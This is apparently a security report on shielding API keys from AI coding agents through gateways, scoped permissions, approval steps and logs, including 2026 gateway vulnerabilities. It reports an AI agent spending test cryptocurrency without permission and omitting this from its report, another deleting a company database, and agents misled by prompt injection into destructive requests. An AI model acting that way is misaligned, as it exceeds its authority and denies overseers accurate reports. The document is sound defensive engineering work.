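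All 16 scored tests had the expected security result. The misplaced key described in the previous section kept the FRED connector from working, but security was scored separately from whether a connector worked.

The results support only the claim that the vault authenticated one service without exposing the key in the places the team searched. The three services that echoed requests back were unrelated to the connectors, so the team didn't test what happens if GitHub returns the key. They also didn't test redirects, changing DNS answers, or an attacker who controls a permitted destination. Their search relied on known key formats and could have missed a key in an unusual format.

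Ghosh's October 2026 paper on Tracekit Box has the same conflict of interest, but the code and tests are public. On 26 October, the system passed all 13 checks on a real virtual machine. Only two of the checks concerned keys. In one, a test server received the real key in the correct header while the virtual machine had only the placeholder. In the other, the proxy blocked the placeholder when a program put it in a different header.

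The paper describes 15 fuzz tests, which give a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones it handles wrongly. They found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy, and the developers have fixed all nine. In the most serious one, the proxy misread an unusual form of web address. It could have added the real key to a request that another server might send on to a different site, while the log showed only the correct host. Three others could have left some or all of a key visible in a response. Checking the host and masking the key are harder than they sound because the proxy has to interpret every request in the same way as the server that receives it.

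Ghosh also writes that, as far as they know, no existing agent sandbox lets an agent use a key that stays outside the sandbox. The comparison includes OpenShell, but NVIDIA's documentation for OpenShell describes this feature, so the comparison is wrong or out of date on that point.

Neither paper measures how much the protection slows an agent down. Ghosh's tests took 28.5 seconds, but this includes downloading the software image, starting the virtual machine and several deliberate waits. The delay per request is probably small compared with a model call that takes several seconds. It could matter more for a job that makes thousands of quick requests, especially if the proxy fetches the key each time.

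Both papers also lack a test against a capable agent trying to get around the system. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against a system with a vault. Ghosh plans to put capable agents in Tracekit Box, tell them to get data or a key out, and report what they try.

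## What can an agent still do with a key that it cannot read?

Credential injection keeps anyone from copying a key and using it elsewhere, but a program in the workspace can still misuse the key by sending a harmful request through the proxy. If a bug report misleads the bug-fixing agent into deleting a repository, the proxy adds the real GitHub token to that request just as it would for a pull request. GitHub receives a valid token and deletes the repository. An infected package can also send its own request with the placeholder, without involving the model. The misuse can continue until the session ends or someone cuts off the workspace.

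### The confused deputy

This is a *confused deputy* problem, in which a trusted program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare let the compiler write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

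Hardy blamed the loss on the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permission to write the customer's files and Tymshare's permission to write its own, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and Tymshare could add more. Tymshare let programs choose between their two authorities, but some soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which identify a file and grant access to it. A customer without access to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

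An agent similarly gets its authority from a company and much of its input from strangers. But the compiler's programmers knew which file served which purpose, so they could have attached the right authority to each. A model can't do this reliably, because the user's request and the stranger's bug report are in the same list of messages.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates freedom from confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that untrusted input can't influence trusted results. An agent that decides what to do partly by reading public bug reports can't meet that standard, so something outside the model has to limit what each action can do.

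### One token, three sets of permissions

Suppose the company hides the agent's GitHub token in a gateway. The token could have full access to every repository the company owns, or write access to only one, `example/shop`. The company could also keep the one-repository token and add a gateway rule that lets the agent open a pull request but not merge it. The table shows what a misled agent could still do in each case.

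| Harmful action | Full access | One repository | One repository, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete any repository | Yes | No | No |
| Copy code and stored keys from other private repositories | Yes | No | No |
| Put unreviewed code in the main branch of `shop` | Yes | Yes, unless GitHub protects the branch | No, if the rule covers every route |
| Overwrite a colleague's branch in `shop` | Yes | Yes, unless GitHub protects the branch | Yes, unless the gateway or GitHub also restricts pushes |
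| Open a pull request with a hidden flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put private information in a pull request that outsiders can read | Yes | Yes, if `shop` is public | Yes, if `shop` is public |
| Start an automated build that has its own keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrowest option still lets the agent propose a bad change, so it depends on a reviewer who reads the code. A pull request can also start a build before anyone reads it. The company should keep production keys out of those builds, or require approval before they run.

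The gateway can enforce the rule by checking each request's method and path:

```
GET    /repos/example/shop/**       allow
POST   /repos/example/shop/pulls    allow
anything else                       deny
```

Blocking only GitHub's address for merging pull requests would be simpler, but a program could still change the main branch in other ways, such as editing a file through the API or using the GraphQL interface. Microsoft reports finding this kind of gap in its own agent platform, where an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel.

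The agent has to push a Git branch before it can open a pull request. Every push to a repository goes to the same web address, with the branch name in the request body, so a gateway rule on method and path can't distinguish a push to a working branch from a push to the main one. Either the gateway has to parse Git's protocol, or GitHub has to protect the main branch. Branch protection is probably the better choice because it still works if the gateway has a flaw.

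GitHub's token permissions can't replace these rules. The same write permission covers pushing a branch and merging a pull request, so any token that lets the agent push a branch also lets it merge, unless something else prevents it.

### Whose permissions should apply?

Many companies would give the agent a *service account*, which belongs to no particular person. If that account can write to every repository and any of the 600 developers can give the agent work, an intern with access only to the documentation could have the agent change the payment system. This is the same problem Hardy described, except that a colleague takes the customer's place, and it doesn't require a prompt injection.

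Using the permissions of whoever started the job prevents this, but it can give the agent too much authority when that person is an administrator. A safer rule combines two limits:

```
agent's permissions = what the user may do ∩ what the task needs
```

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. An administrator who assigns the agent a bug in `shop` may be able to delete any repository, but the agent can't, because the task doesn't require it.

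This rule limits how much of a developer's access a stranger can use through prompt injection, but it doesn't stop the injection itself. When a developer starts a job that reads a stranger's bug report, the agent may follow instructions in the report using the developer's permissions.

The agent should still have its own identity, so that the company can distinguish its actions from the developer's. This can affect code review, because GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it. If the agent works under the developer's account, somebody else has to approve the change. If it has its own account, the developer who instructed it may be able to approve the result alone, so a company that wants two people to check each change has to require a second reviewer.

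The gateway's log should name the agent and the user, as in this invented entry:

```
user       dev-214
agent      bug-fixer, session 8141
task       fix issue 392 in example/shop
request    PUT /repos/example/shop/pulls/77/merge
decision   denied: merging requires a person
```

The log has to be outside the workspace because the agent's own account of its work may be incomplete. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, reports that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. A payment log would have recorded the spending, and a spending limit of zero would have blocked it.

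### Spending limits, action history and approval

Some requests are harmful only when repeated or combined with others. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox from Amazon Web Services that keeps one history of an agent's commands, tool calls and network requests. A rule can use that history to let an agent push code only after the tests pass, or to block web requests after the agent reads a folder of customer data. Another example rule caps a payments service at $100 a day. In Amazon's walkthrough, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait.

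Such limits control the amount of activity better than its content. An agent could make the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail, and a single Slack message can reveal a password. Caps for each agent add up across 600 workspaces, so the company also needs an overall cap.

Strands Box's history can also have gaps. If the operator gives the agent direct access to a file, reading the file leaves no entry, and the customer-data rule would miss it. Marc Brooker, who wrote Amazon's companion post on the design, acknowledges that Strands Box relies on more trusted code than some alternatives, and that bugs in that code could let an agent bypass the policy. He also says Strands Box's rules can look hard to read. Hardy made a similar complaint about Tymshare's system, where the conditions for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

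Human approval makes the most sense for irreversible actions, such as deleting a repository, sending a payment or emailing a customer. If the company asks for approval for much more than that, people will probably stop reading the requests. The approval prompt should come from the gateway and describe the actual request, because a misled agent's summary could be wrong. It should also identify the target, since a request to delete an empty test repository can look almost the same as one to delete the company's main product. The bug-fixing agent's merge is a natural place for approval, because a reviewer can see the whole change at once.

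### Azure SRE Agent after a year in production

In August 2026, Microsoft described how its engineers, including Mehta and Agarwal, combined several of these controls in Azure SRE Agent after a year in production. The *runtime*, the trusted software around the model, now makes decisions about authority. Microsoft's security documentation lists separate components for the agent's reasoning, tools, credentials and network traffic. Each tool call starts a new process in the sandbox, and anything that process starts ends when the call does.

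Tools such as Git receive a handle in place of a real credential. Each handle works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A handle for pushing a branch to one repository can't push to another repository or change its settings. Handles are more restrictive than ordinary placeholders, which work for any permitted request during the session. If malicious software copies a handle after Git has used it, the copy won't work. But a misled agent can still start a new push and receive a new handle, so it can misuse any operation that the policy permits.

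Hiding the platform's credentials also didn't protect secrets in the material the agent was investigating. In one case, the agent found a credential in a customer's repository, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. That left copies in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing the credential. The team is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it, though the filter can remove only the secrets it recognises.

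On production systems, the agent can currently read without asking, needs a person's approval to change anything, and can't delete. The team wants to replace this rule with an independent check that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. Such a check might have caught the mistaken virtual machine shutdown from the first section, because the evidence was incomplete when the logging service failed. The approval policy in place at the time didn't cover the path that the shutdown used. Mehta and Agarwal call this layer the least settled part of their design.

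Several people can share one Azure SRE Agent, which raises the confused deputy problem again. A user with few permissions could teach the agent something that stays in its memory and influences a later session with an administrator. So before the model starts reasoning, the user's role determines which tools, memory, resources and credentials are available. Under the team's rule, the runtime may narrow a caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it.

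Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes an order of steps that fits this rule less neatly. The agent first tries its own identity, and asks to use a person's permissions only if its own are insufficient. The customer gives that identity either Reader or Privileged access when creating the agent. A Privileged agent may be able to make changes that the person asking couldn't make directly, so the role checks and the approval step have to block those changes. A Reader agent has to borrow permissions to make a change, and only an administrator of the agent can authorise that. Reader access therefore seems better for a shared agent, although it causes more interruptions.

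Customers can also review what the agent did. Microsoft's *Security Overview* says that the conversation record includes a history of tool calls with summaries of their results, and that usage data goes to the customer's own monitoring service.

Mehta and Agarwal's evidence is their experience with four incidents and the gaps they later closed. One gap was that an MCP server could change what its tools did after the team had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect this. They say the redesign let the agent do more without supervision, but they don't measure how much more. They also don't compare the rate of harmful actions before and after the redesign, count legitimate actions that the controls blocked, or report a test in which an attacker tried to get past the controls. The incidents are good evidence that the old design had weaknesses, but much weaker evidence of how well the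 new one works.

### OpenAI's persistent agents

A *persistent agent* keeps running between tasks, remembers earlier work, and may take requests from a whole team. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from earlier sections, is a well-known example. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that such agents are insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, independent action, extensions and privileged access in one loop. According to OpenClaw's documentation, putting an entire agent in a virtual machine doesn't solve this, because the credentials and the command line are still inside the same boundary. OpenClaw separates a trusted gateway from the untrusted part that runs commands.

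*Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes how OpenAI combines trusted control-plane services with Codex's sandbox, Auto-review, agent identities and monitoring. The control-plane services can hold authority outside the workspace. Because each agent has its own identity, the company can trace an action to the agent responsible and cut off only that agent.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar design for the company's always-on consumer agents. Each agent has its own computer, users can write custom rules for it, and a separate check runs before it acts.

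*OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announced a platform for managing persistent agents. The platform began at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation and is now testing it internally. Lin writes that OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases and plugins. An OpenAI engineer describes one, called Androidclaw, that investigates a complaint, finds a fix, publishes a pull request with video evidence, and merges it.

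Androidclaw therefore has the permission that the example company withheld from its bug-fixing agent. The engineer doesn't say whether a person approves the change first. Merging without approval might be reasonable if the tests are good and the team can reverse mistakes quickly, but it removes a reviewer's last chance to catch a harmful change.

The engineer's praise is evidence that the agent is useful, but it doesn't include a count of bad merges or misused permissions. The Auto-review results from Trębacz and colleagues cover Codex coding sessions, where one user usually sets the task. They may not apply to an agent that reads a team's messages for months, because a misleading message could stay in its memory and affect later work.

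### Do narrow permissions make hiding the key unnecessary?

If a company has limited its token to one repository, hiding the token from the agent may seem unnecessary. A thief who stole it would seem to gain only what a misled agent could already do, and the company would not have to run a gateway.

But some of the narrowest limits exist only in the gateway. In the example, GitHub would accept the token for a merge, but the gateway's rule blocks the merge. A thief who copies the token can send the request straight to GitHub from another machine and avoid the rule. The same applies to spending caps, message limits and approval steps that the gateway enforces.

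Theft also gives an attacker more time. They can misuse a key through the gateway only while the job is running, but they can use a copied token until it expires or someone revokes it, perhaps long after the company has deleted the workspace.

Hiding the key from the agent also makes it easier to tell who sent a request. The same token may appear in GitHub's log whether the request came from the agent or a thief. If every legitimate request passes through the gateway, each one should also appear in the gateway's log. A request that appears only in GitHub's log is therefore a strong sign that someone has obtained the token.

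The objection is partly right when the service itself enforces narrow permissions, accepts the token only from the company's network, and makes it expire within minutes. Hiding such a token adds little protection, and running a gateway for it may not be worth it. But few services offer all three restrictions, and malware inside the company's network can still use a token that works from there.

The argument about time is weaker for persistent agents, whose sessions may last for months. For them, hiding the key limits misuse only if the agent's authority expires after each task, as Microsoft's handles do. Even a short session is long enough for an irreversible mistake. The agent in the PocketOS case deleted the company's database in nine seconds. A task that includes permission to delete therefore needs a person's approval before the deletion.

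## Does a central key store become a single point of failure?

If the example company keeps its keys in one gateway for all 600 workspaces, an attacker who breaks into it can take every key the agents use. The attacker can also read the requests passing through, including prompts and private code, and can send requests that GitHub will accept as the company's own. If the gateway crashes, all 600 agents stop. If the keys were kept in the workspaces instead, an attacker would have to break into all 600, or get malicious code into a package they all install, to do as much damage, and a crash in one workspace would not stop the others.

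Flaws in two widely used gateways during 2026 show that this is a realistic worry.

### A gateway that let users choose the destination

GitLab's AI Gateway passes requests from GitLab's AI features to a model provider and adds the cloud credentials. In August 2026, GitLab disclosed CVE-2026-19889, a flaw that let a logged-in user with access to GitLab's agent platform alter the data describing a model so that the gateway sent requests to an outside address. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19889* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, reports that this exposed credentials for Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock and rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10. In late August, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19889* (2026) recorded that a proof of concept existed but that the flaw was not on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

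The underlying mistake was letting a user's data decide where a key goes. OpenShell avoids one version of this mistake by taking the address for requesting new tokens from a fixed profile. According to NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, nobody can override that address when configuring token renewal.

A default-deny egress policy on the gateway itself would probably have contained CVE-2026-19889. A model gateway needs to reach very few destinations, so its allowlist can be short. If the list had contained only the exact hostnames of the company's model services, the firewall would have blocked the gateway's attempt to send the credentials to the attacker. A wildcard covering all of Amazon's or Google's cloud would have protected much less.

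The answer is less clear for another flaw that GitLab disclosed the same day. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-75871* (2026) describes how a user could override the `Host` header on the gateway's requests, which exposed Vertex credentials and private signing keys. Intruder, a vulnerability tracker, lists this flaw at 9.6. The `Host` header identifies which site a request is for when a server hosts several. GitLab's description doesn't explain how changing the header redirected the request. If the connection still went to an allowed cloud address, and the cloud provider used the header to route the request to another customer, a filter on addresses or TLS hostnames would have let it through. A proxy that decrypts requests could have compared the header with the permitted hostname and blocked the request if they didn't match.

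An egress policy also can't stop data from leaving in a reply. In February 2026, GitLab fixed a flaw, scored 9.9 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1868* (2026), that could let a user crash the gateway or run code on it. The gateway has to answer its users, so an attacker who controlled it might have received the keys in an ordinary response.

### Two problems at LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the package from the March 2026 thefts described earlier, is both a library and a model gateway. Attackers uploaded the first malicious version to the PyPI registry at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The company's account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI says two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI ran the registry and received its first report from a user 79 minutes after the upload. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply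 Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave an early count of over 40,000 downloads, about a third of PyPI's later total.

The exposure could have lasted much longer. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, people noticed the malware because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash a machine.

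The malware could take almost any credential on a machine that installed it, and on a gateway those would include the keys for every model provider. LiteLLM told affected users to treat all credentials on those machines as stolen. Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image kept their keys, because the image uses fixed versions of its dependencies. The malware could still have taken credentials from the laptop of any developer who installed the newest version of the library that morning.

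The attack also began with keys stored beside untrusted software. Dholakia and Jaff explain that every step of LiteLLM's build process shared one environment, which held permanent publishing credentials in environment variables. The security scanner Trivy ran there without a fixed version, so a compromised copy could read those credentials. The case supports both sides of the argument, because a gateway's supplier can become a way into many companies at once, but the attackers got into this supplier through a key that was accessible to a program that didn't need it.

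The other problem was in the gateway's own code. When a program presented a key, LiteLLM put the key's text directly into a database query. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) explains that someone without an account could use this to read the gateway's database and access the credentials it managed. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attacks began 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's public database on 24 April. The attackers went directly to the tables that store keys and settings. The security company Sysdig, which observed the attacks, described the activity as "not a confirmed compromise". CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May.

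The flaw was in every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range includes 1.82.6 and 1.83.0, which didn't contain the malware from the March attack and which LiteLLM had recommended as safe afterwards. Dholakia and Jaff had also written in March that, as far as their investigation could tell, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in. So although a supplier's audit is useful, a company shouldn't rely on it alone.

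Outbound rules would have done little here, since the attacker could read the data in the reply to their own request. Inbound rules would have helped more, because if only the workspaces can connect to the gateway, an attacker has to get into one of them first. LiteLLM says the practical impact depends partly on who can reach the gateway over the network.

Patching quickly would also have helped, but companies are often slow to patch. CPO Magazine (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which the median time to patch was 43 days. A company that patched LiteLLM at that pace would have left the flaw open for about six weeks after the attacks started.

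### One large loss or many small ones

When keys are scattered, a single leak does less damage, but people are slow to repair it. GitGuardian retested leaked secrets from 2022 and found that the share that still worked fell by only about six percentage points between January 2025 and January 2026. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) quotes a median of 94 days to deal with secrets found in GitHub repositories. That is much quicker than GitGuardian's result suggests, perhaps because the median counts only secrets that somebody eventually dealt with.

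A small calculation shows how isolation and replacement speed affect the comparison. Suppose each of the 600 workspaces has four keys of its own, or one gateway holds all 2,400. Count one *key-day* for each day that a thief can use one key:

```
expected key-days per year =
    leaks per year × keys exposed per leak × days until replaced
```

As in the earlier example, each workspace has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, which gives an average of 0.6 leaks a year across all workspaces. The probabilities for both the workspaces and the gateway are invented.

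| Where the keys are | Leaks per year | Keys exposed per leak | Days until replaced | Key-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the workspaces | 0.6 | 4 | 94 | 226 |
| In a poorly isolated gateway | 0.01 | 2,400 | 94 | 2,256 |
| In a poorly isolated gateway | 0.01 | 2,400 | 1 | 24 |
| In a well isolated gateway | 0.001 | 2,400 | 94 | 226 |
| In a well isolated gateway | 0.001 | 2,400 | 1 | 2.4 |

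If a gateway is as likely to leak as a single workspace and the company replaces keys equally slowly, the two arrangements are equally risky. A gateway that is ten times likelier to leak is ten times riskier, unless the company can replace all 2,400 keys within a day. Fast replacement would help the scattered keys just as much, reducing their exposure to 2.4 key-days. But it is much easier with a gateway, which gives the company one place to change keys and a complete list of the keys to change.

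The averages don't reflect that losing 2,400 keys at once is probably worse than losing four keys on 600 occasions, because the thief can use them together and the company has to respond to everything on the same day. This is a disadvantage of the gateway, though an infected package in all 600 workspaces would cause the same loss. A day is also a long time for a thief with an automated tool, as the Nx thefts showed.

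It is hard to say which leak rate is realistic. A gateway doesn't need to install packages for each job or run code from strangers, so it should be easier to protect than a workspace. But it is a more attractive target, and hundreds of programs must be able to connect to it.

### Making the gateway safer

The company can limit a break-in by running several gateways, divided by team or by how sensitive the keys are. With ten gateways of 60 workspaces each, an attacker who breaks into one gets 240 keys. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* explains that every sandbox on an OpenShell gateway shares one model provider, so teams that need different model accounts also need separate gateways. Running ten gateways also means updating ten systems. If all ten run the same software, a flaw like LiteLLM's affects all of them, so the separation protects most when each gateway accepts connections only from its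 own workspaces.

A gateway needs to use keys, but it doesn't need a function that reveals them. A breach at the hosting company Vercel illustrates the risk of such a function. Vercel (2026) reports that in April an attacker used a compromised third-party AI tool to take over an employee's accounts, then moved into the company's systems and decrypted settings that customers had stored there. Customers could mark a setting as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it later. The attacker obtained settings without this mark, and Vercel said it had no evidence of access to the sensitive ones, according to Bastion's *Vercel April 2026 Data Breach* (2026). An administrator who forgets a key can replace it, so a company loses little by making stored keys unreadable.

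Short-lived tokens reduce what a misdirected request can leak. OpenShell's gateway can keep a permanent secret, exchange it for temporary tokens, and put only those tokens in requests. If a flaw like GitLab's sent such a request to an attacker, the token would soon stop working. An attacker who got the permanent secret could keep creating new tokens, so the gateway has to protect that secret more carefully than the tokens.

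One way to do so is to encrypt the stored secrets with a key held in a *hardware security module*, a device that decrypts data on request but never releases its key. An attacker who copied the database would have only encrypted text. This doesn't stop an attacker who controls the running gateway, because the gateway can use the device to decrypt any secret it needs. Encryption also fails to protect the secrets if the key is kept in the gateway's ordinary settings, which the LiteLLM attackers also tried to read.

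The gateway's software should change only when the company decides to change it. PyPI recommends *lock files*, which record the exact version and fingerprint of every package, so the installer rejects anything else. It also suggests refusing packages less than about three days old. Either measure would have kept out the March malware, as long as nobody locked in a malicious version that day.

Pinning versions makes it easier to miss a security fix. LiteLLM had released the fix for its database flaw before it announced the flaw on 20 April, so a three-day wait to install it would still have ended before the first attacks, but other fixes may be more urgent. PyPI therefore advises combining the delay with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, and notes that two common update tools skip the delay for security fixes. Operators of GitLab's gateway have to watch for patches especially closely. GitLab's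 *Self-hosted AI Gateway* says that the gateway's patches come out separately from GitLab's own, and that GitLab doesn't announce most of them.

Few people should be able to change where the gateway sends requests, and the person who adds a destination shouldn't be the only one who approves it. PacketSafari's *AI Endpoint Egress Approval* describes this separation in a network analysis product, where saving the settings for a new model provider never opens a network path. The path needs separate approval. Under this rule, a user who changed a model's settings, as in CVE-2026-19889, would still have no route to a new address. Administrators' accounts also need protection, since the attacker at Vercel got in through an employee.

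Logs should go to a separate system that the gateway can add to but not edit. Vercel found additional victims by searching its records of who had read which settings. LiteLLM advised customers whose gateways had been open to untrusted networks to search their database's query history. An attacker who controlled a gateway could erase both kinds of record if they were stored only there. The logs shouldn't contain the keys. OpenShell's renewal logs, for example, include each credential's name and expiry time but not its value.

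### Replacing keys and surviving an outage

When an operator changes a model key in OpenShell, running sandboxes start using the new one within about five seconds by default, without being rebuilt. Other keys can take longer. In NemoClaw, a product that uses OpenShell, changing a messaging token or the web search settings requires rebuilding or recreating the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *Credential Rotation*. Docker's proxy reuses a fetched key for 55 minutes by default, so it could keep sending an old key for nearly that long.

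The five seconds cover only the delivery of the new key. Somebody still has to notice the theft, create a new key at GitHub or the model provider, and cancel the old one. In a planned replacement, the company should create the new key, deliver it, check that jobs work, and then cancel the old one, so that no jobs fail. After a theft, it should usually cancel the old key first and accept that some jobs will fail. Deleting the project that used the key isn't enough. Vercel warned its customers that a stolen secret could still give access to their production systems even after they deleted their Vercel accounts.

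Outages are a more ordinary risk. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, which leaves all 600 agents idle. The company can run a second copy on another machine, but the keys could then be stolen from either one. It should also update one copy at a time, because a faulty release could otherwise stop both.

If the gateway fails, the agents should pause. A backup plan that puts real keys in the workspaces would undo the protection, and an attacker could trigger it by crashing the gateway. OpenShell follows the safer rule for expired keys by failing any request that depends on one instead of forwarding it.

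The company should test the plan by switching the gateway off at a quiet time. The agents should stop without losing their work and continue when the gateway returns. Administrators also need a way to log in to GitHub and the model provider without the gateway, so they can cancel keys if an attack takes the gateway down.

### Who can keep a simpler arrangement

A developer working alone doesn't need a central service. A proxy on their own computer, with the keys in the system keychain, already keeps those keys out of the workspace. If the proxy accepts connections only from sandboxes on that computer, strangers on the internet can't reach it the way they could an exposed LiteLLM gateway. A break-in or outage affects only that developer's keys and agents. A shared gateway would add a server to patch and put more people's keys at risk, with little benefit.

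The same arrangement can suit a small team if each member has separate keys with narrow permissions and can list and replace them all within about an hour. It becomes harder to justify once agents run unattended on servers, several people share a key, or nobody is sure which keys exist.

A small company that needs central storage but has nobody to maintain a gateway may be better off with a hosted one. When GitLab (2026) announced the fix for February's critical flaw, it had already repaired the gateway it hosts, while customers who ran their own still had to upgrade. But a hosting provider holds many companies' keys, as Vercel did. A customer should therefore check that the provider's staff can't view stored keys, and keep a list of what to replace if the provider has a breach.
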